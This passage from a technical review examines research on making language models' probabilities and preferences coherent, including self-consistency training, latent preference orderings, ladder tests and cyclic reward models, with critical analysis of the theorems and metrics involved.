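They then fine-tuned the model to skip the drift. Let pₖ be the model's present prediction of its k-th answer from now, averaged over simulated answers in between. The self-consistency loss is

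L = average of H(pₘ, pₖ) over pairs of steps with k < m

where H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a), the cross-entropy, is lowest for a given p when q equals p. Training treats the later prediction pₘ as a fixed target and moves the earlier prediction toward it. In the example with drift, it would push the initial 60% toward 68%. Like the alphabetical judge, a model that always answered A with certainty would get a perfect score of zero.

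After this training, drift fell substantially in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, another open-weight model. The training questions all came from CSQA, a test of common sense, but drift also fell on AI2-ARC (school science) and TinyMMLU (general knowledge). The table shows accuracy and Brier scores for Llama. These Brier scores add up the errors across all options, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Method | CSQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
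|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0%, 0.345 | 80.5%, 0.298 | 61.2%, 0.563 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0%, 0.643 | 62.6%, 0.522 | 46.0%, 0.625 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0%, 0.432 | 80.7%, 0.328 | 61.2%, 0.509 |
| After training, five seeds | 77.0%, 0.330 | 80.5%, 0.287 | 62.2%, 0.512 |

After training, accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary question, and Brier scores were slightly better. On AI2-ARC and TinyMMLU, however, OLMo's Brier scores were slightly worse than with an ordinary question. Kim and colleagues accept that a model can satisfy the martingale property and still be badly calibrated.

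Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can access only after several answers. The second row of the table makes this hard to believe. Without seeds, answers drawn from long lists were much less accurate than the model's ordinary answer, by 28 points on CSQA. If the settled belief were the true one, it would be strange for the model to be so much more accurate when asked once. They also describe a feedback loop in which the model conditions on its own recent answers. That alone could make its probabilities settle, whether or not they reflect anything it believed before.

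### What the theorem on new questions assumes

Kim and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the training should carry over to new questions. It states that, with high probability, the average drift over k steps is at most

C(k) × √(training loss + G)

where G is a limit on how much larger the loss can be on new questions than on the training questions.

The theorem requires G to shrink to zero as the number of training questions grows. This amounts to assuming that the training generalizes, which is much of what one would want the theorem to prove. The experiments used at most 20 training questions for Llama and 12 for OLMo, and standard guarantees of this kind are rarely informative for a network with billions of weights and so few examples. The theorem also applies only to new questions from the same source as the training questions, so it doesn't cover the improvement measured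 on AI2-ARC and TinyMMLU.

Two further assumptions are that there are enough simulated answers to estimate each pₖ accurately and that every pair of steps has some chance of appearing in the loss. In practice, the training looked at most six answers ahead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but say the instability occurs only at the beginning.

The bound also has a more serious problem than these assumptions. It uses the full cross-entropy loss, which stays above zero when two predictions agree unless both are certain. For a model that steadily gives two options 70% and 30%, the loss is 0.61 even with no drift. With the paper's way of choosing pairs of steps, C(k) is about 7, so the theorem limits this model's drift to 5.5, although drift can't exceed 2 anyway. The proof drops the uncertainty in the target as a constant, but the final bound still includes it. Subtracting it would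 repair the theorem, but the bound would rule something out only if the remaining loss and G added up to less than 0.08.

The experiments show transfer to new subjects, but the main tests used multiple-choice questions and checked whether a model's answers to a single question were consistent with each other. A model could pass these tests and still give incompatible answers to a question and its negation.

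### Self-training in an artificial language

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested whether a model could become coherent by training on its own output. They first trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language that could express only the order of 200 items, with statements such as "a is below b" and "b is above a". Each model's training texts came from 15 simulated authors. Every author ranked the items consistently, but the authors disagreed with one another.

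The models were inconsistent after this training, although no author had contradicted themselves. Betz and Richardson's earlier paper, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, explains this as a voting paradox. Suppose three authors rank three items from lowest to highest as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two authors put a below b, two put b below c, and two put c below a. A model that learns each statement separately, according to how many authors support it, ends up ranking the items in a cycle.

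The model's probabilities in this example are coherent, although its verdicts form a cycle. It gives each of the three statements a probability of 2/3, which is the chance that a randomly picked author would assert it. One of Betz and Richardson's measures would still count a violation, because it requires the probability that a is below c (1/3) to be at least the product of the other two (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9). They acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the laws of probability. The probabilities themselves can become incoherent when authors are silent about some pairs, because different groups of authors then determine different probabilities. The earlier paper found more inconsistency when the texts left out statements that followed from others.

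For self-training, a model repeated the following loop 300 times:

1. Pick out some statements that it believes strongly.
2. Write texts that continue from those statements.
3. Keep the well-formed sentences from the texts to which it gives the highest scores.
4. Train on these sentences, mixed with some from the original texts.

Self-training markedly improved both probabilistic coherence and logical consistency, even though nothing in the training loop checked for contradictions. The original texts often contained deductions, such as "a is below b, b is below c, so a is below c", and the models had learned to write the same way. They could therefore write out the consequences of their strongest beliefs and train on them. In the earlier experiments, the models' beliefs grew more definite as they became more coherent, so the improvement didn't come from becoming noncommittal.

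The researchers measured belief in "a is below b" by hiding the word "below" and recording the probability the model gave it. The probability of the negation, "a is above b", came from the same blank, so the two summed to almost one automatically. Comparing "a is below b" with "b is above a" was a stricter test because it required two separate predictions.

These models came closer than most to learning a single ranking, but they did so in a setting that contained nothing else. The original texts also included examples of every logical relation in the tests, so the improvement doesn't show transfer to a new relation.

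### Learning from a Bayesian model's predictions

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead took their coherent examples from a Bayesian model, a program that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. They fine-tuned language models to imitate its predictions. One use is recommending products to someone whose preferences become clear only over several choices. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without this training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

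Suppose half of all customers care mainly about price and choose the cheaper of two flights 90% of the time, while the other half care about speed and choose it 30% of the time. The Bayesian model first predicts a 60% chance that a new customer will take the cheaper flight. If the customer does, the chance that they care mainly about price rises from 50% to 75%, and the predicted chance that they will choose the cheaper flight next time also rises to 75%. If they take the faster flight instead, that prediction falls to 37.5%. The average of the later predictions is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.60, the same as the first prediction, so the martingale property holds without a penalty for violating it.

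A language model trained on customers' actual choices learns from each one only whether the customer took the cheaper flight. Imitating the Bayesian predictions also teaches it how confident it should have been, and all the predictions for a customer follow from the same assumptions about what people want.

Qiu and colleagues found that the ability to learn from evidence carried over to new domains. This supports transfer more strongly than improvement on new questions of the same kind would, because a model that had memorized how flight customers behave would be unlikely to improve elsewhere. But a model could learn well from evidence and still give probabilities for an event and its negation that don't sum to one, because making Bayesian predictions about which product a customer will choose gives it no practice with negated questions.

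## Whether a model has one ranking or several

A model's preferences can be inconsistent for at least two reasons. It may have one ranking and make random errors, or it may have several rankings and switch among them. Training against contradictions would remove the errors in the first case, but in the second it could make the model discard all its rankings except one.

### Fitting one scale to noisy choices

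Researchers can't observe a ranking directly, so they fit one to a model's choices and check how well it predicts other choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak." They asked 23 models available by early 2025 which of two outcomes they would prefer, and presented each pair in both orders.

They assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average each time the model considers it. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the chance that the model picks x over y is

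P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated an outcome's utility from a model's internal state while it read that outcome alone. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. This supports an underlying ranking, because the model had nothing to compare the outcome with, but it doesn't prove that the model uses this information when it chooses.

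Cycles were rare partly because some comparisons were easy. The outcomes included receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any ranking would put those three in the same order.

### Making one option better

A harder test changes an option slightly. Suppose a model would rather receive an ordinary generator than a kayak, and an excellent generator than an ordinary one. It should then prefer the excellent generator to the kayak, because otherwise its preferences form a cycle.

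Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, from worst to best. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and the researchers kept only those whose order GPT-5.5 could reliably recover. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, again showing each pair in both orders.

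This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps over one statement. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The lowest pass rate was 10.1%, for a model with no training after pretraining, and the highest was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

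Six models were each tested with reasoning off and on. The last two columns show the share of curves with a statistically significant trend.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
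| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models. Size didn't have a clear effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

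However, the pass rate is a rough measure, because noise can make a curve fail even when the model has one ranking. If a model's true chances of choosing two neighboring steps were 50% and 55%, and its 20 answers for each step were independent, the step with the 55% chance would score lower about a third of the time. The average curve was close to a curve without reversals, which could account for 93% of its variation.

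Flat curves also pass. They should pass when a statement is much better or much worse than everything on the ladder, but a model that always picks the first option would also pass, because it would score 50% at every step. Significant trends became rarer with reasoning in all six models, so part of the gain from reasoning may come from flatter curves.

The results therefore show that a single exact ranking doesn't explain the choices. They don't distinguish a noisy ranking from several rankings.

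### A test for one noisy ranking

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tries to determine whether a model has one ranking or several. It tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four different prompts.

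The test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. (The Bradley-Terry model predicts 90%.) If A beats C only 60% of the time, the majority verdicts contain no cycle, but the rate is 20 points below the rule's minimum.

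The rule holds for any single ranking with the same amount of noise on every item. The chance that one item beats another then depends only on the gap between their scores, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

Even a model that follows the rule will seem to break it sometimes, because the researchers only have a limited sample of its choices. They handle this in three steps:

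1. Calculate how often each item wins on average.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the result of a comparison from the gap between two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as a bigger gap never lowers the chance of winning.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and compare their violations with the model's.

For every reported combination of model and task, the real violations were larger than the simulated ones. This was still true when the researchers looked at each prompt and order separately, so position bias and wording changes can't explain the whole result.

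Some of the differences were tiny. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the average violation exceeded the simulated one by 0.02 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 3.3 points for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. The 0.02-point difference is statistically significant but hardly matters, and it might come from the test itself, which relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.

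The test also doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, whose model allows some items to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity by 23 points, although all three items lie on one scale.

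A cycle in the majority verdicts would be stronger evidence, because in Mazeika and colleagues' model the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time. The researchers give one example, in which gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But a single example doesn't show how common such cycles are.

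### Counting the orderings

The proposed explanation is that a model has several orderings and picks one at random for each comparison. The researchers combine several Bradley-Terry models to represent this:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) s(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the chance of using ordering k, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ordering, and αₖ is the share of choices made by coin flip. The function s is the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

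They fit up to five orderings and report an effective number of orderings, which accounts for how often each one is used. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, while two used 90% and 10% of the time count as 1.38.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
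| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The highest numbers are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be higher. The method was also less reliable on simulated data with five orderings.

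In eight cases the effective number is 1.00, even though the earlier test rejects a single ranking in each. These include Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas and OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess violation was 7.7 points, almost as large as DeepSeek's on the moral dilemmas. Something other than switching must cause the violations in these eight cases. Some items could be noisier than others, as in the example with A, B and C, or the model could make errors on particular pairs that no ordering predicts.

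A test on held-out pairs gives better evidence for several orderings. The researchers removed all comparisons of some pairs, fit models with one ordering and with several to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The models with several orderings usually predicted them at least as well as those with one, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

When a model seems to have several orderings, they can reflect different values or factual confusion. People's answers to the moral dilemmas gave an effective number of 2.57 orderings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, and Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled it. Another, with a weight of 26%, favored doctors and executives. On city populations, DeepSeek's main ordering ranked Denver 41st, while two others with a combined weight of 41% ranked it third. Denver is 19th, so there is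 no reason to preserve either view.

### How coherent orderings can produce more cycles than coin flips

Suppose a model has three rankings from best to worst, ABC, BCA and CAB, and picks one at random for each comparison. It then ranks A over B with probability 2/3, and likewise B over C and C over A, as in the voting paradox described earlier.

The model produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the opposite cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, for a total of 1/3. Coin flips produce a cycle 1/4 of the time, so by this measure the model with three coherent orderings looks worse than one with no preferences.

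If the model uses the orderings with probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃, its rate of cycles works out to

(1 − w₁² − w₂² − w₃²) / 2

With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, the rate of cycles is 17%. It reaches zero only if the model always uses the same ordering. A penalty on cycles in sampled verdicts would therefore push the model to keep one ordering and drop the other two. The ordering it kept would tend to be the one with the largest weight at the start, whether or not it was the best.

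A penalty on probabilities could avoid this. Each ordering makes either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" true, so in any mixture of orderings their probabilities sum to between 1 and 2. For the model above, the sum is exactly 2, so it would incur no penalty. If a model gave each statement a probability of 90%, the sum would be 2.7, which no mixture of orderings can produce.

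The choices alone can't prove that a model switches among orderings. A model with no orderings could favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three, and its answers to separate questions would look the same as those of a model that switches.

### Whether training should leave only one ordering

The main argument for a single ordering is that people can rely on the verdicts. A judge that switches between orderings may rank the same two essays differently for two students, and its ranking may depend on which comparisons someone requests. Sorting algorithms that assume transitivity can also give wrong results. Ajayi and colleagues add that it is hard to trust an agent when we can't predict much about its choice in one situation from its choice in a similar one. They suggest using their coherence measure as a training reward in future work.

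The argument against it is that people disagree about values for legitimate reasons. If a model had the same mixture of moral orderings as the human answers, a penalty on cycles would probably erase the 26% view and keep the 59% view, even though no one had decided that the majority was right. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* warns that treating a model's preferences as a single function can average over orderings that different users would endorse.

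A single ranking can also be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Training such a model to be more consistent would make it apply that preference more reliably.

The case for a single ordering is strongest on questions of fact, where at most one ordering can be right and labels can show which. On questions of value, keeping the same ordering throughout a task matters more than having only one. A developer could let the model use different orderings in different assigned roles and train it to keep the same one within each role. This would fit Andrews's advice to test coherence one role at a time.

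### Methods that keep cyclic preferences

REPAIR and ELSPR remove cycles from preference data before training. Other methods are designed to learn from cyclic preferences without removing the cycles.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model called the General Preference Model. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The usual reward model gives each answer one number, so its preferences must form a ranking. The General Preference Model gives each answer a list of numbers instead.

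In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle. The preference for one answer over another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a probability. If A, B and C lie at 0°, 120° and 240°, the angle from each to the next is 120°, which has a sine of 0.87. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%.

The researchers built four datasets with cyclic preferences, such as one that favored instruction-following over honesty, honesty over helpfulness, and helpfulness over instruction-following. The General Preference Model predicted held-out pairs with 100% accuracy on all four, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model could score at most 67% on complete cycles, although the researchers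 compare its scores with random guessing.

The benefit on more ordinary data is less clear. Language models trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval than those trained with the other kind of reward model, but they also gave longer answers. When AlpacaEval corrected for length, their win rates after the last round of training were lower in all four comparisons.

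Points on a circle also can't represent a cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it. That answer would need all the others to lie within the half circle on one side of it, but a cycle has to go all the way around. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that more dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of dimensions some cycles still cause this problem. Their solution adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

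preference for i over j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic part

An answer with a large enough score r beats all the others, however complicated the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, this approach averaged 57.6% accuracy with a small base model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry, and 71.0% with a larger one, compared with 70.1%. The gains may be small because most of the benchmark tests whether models pick a correct answer over incorrect ones, which a single score can do.

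*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROSPER, a method for training a language model with a judge whose preferences are cyclic. Suppose the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the model always gives the same answer, one of the others beats it. But if the model gives each answer a third of the time, it wins as often as it loses against any of them. So training can have a sensible goal even when no answer is best.

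PROSPER applies this idea to judges that use a checklist. Combining several criteria into one verdict can create cycles, as in the earlier example of rigor, vividness and richness. PROSPER therefore keeps the criteria separate. For each prompt, it finds the criterion on which the model does worst against strong alternatives and trains the model to improve on it. The researchers found that judging each criterion separately made cycles less common but did not eliminate them.

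The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PROSPER, with a version of PROSPER that used one overall verdict, and with an existing method that combines the checklist scores into a weighted total.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 25.3% |
| Weighted total | 42.5% | 17.2% |
| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2% | 38.2% |
| PROSPER | 49.2% | 37.6% |

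Keeping the criteria separate clearly helped on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, but not on AlpacaEval.

These methods preserve cycles in the reward model or the judge, but this doesn't show that the trained language model itself has several rankings. A model trained with PROSPER could write varied answers and still have a single ranking when someone asks it to compare them.

### Testing a model before and after consistency training

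None of the three studies of models' own preferences reports running its tests before and after consistency training. In the closest experiment, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that training can change a model's preferences, but it doesn't show whether training reduces the number of rankings a model has.

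A direct experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose 50 items and leave some pairs and some wordings out of the training.
2. Before training, ask the model about every pair many times in separate sessions, using both orders and all the wordings.
3. Train one copy with a consistency penalty and another on the same labels without it.
4. Repeat the questions with both copies. Measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity and fit the mixture of orderings again.

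If the penalty gives the model one ranking, violations should fall to the level of simulated noise on the untrained pairs and wordings too, and the same ordering should fit all of them. If the penalty only makes the model's answers to the trained questions consistent, violations should remain on the others. The copy trained without the penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels alone.

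Comparing the orderings before and after training would also show what the model lost. If the effective number of orderings falls from three to one, the remaining ordering may match one of the original three, which would mean training kept that one and removed the others. Otherwise, training has blended the originals or created a new ordering.

The effective number should not be the only measure. The researchers' simulations show that the method can't recover the orderings reliably when most choices are random, so training that made the model answer at random could produce a misleading count. Ladders would be a useful check, as long as the researchers count flat curves separately. A model that had learned one ranking should choose a better version of an option more often than a worse one, even when neither appeared in training.
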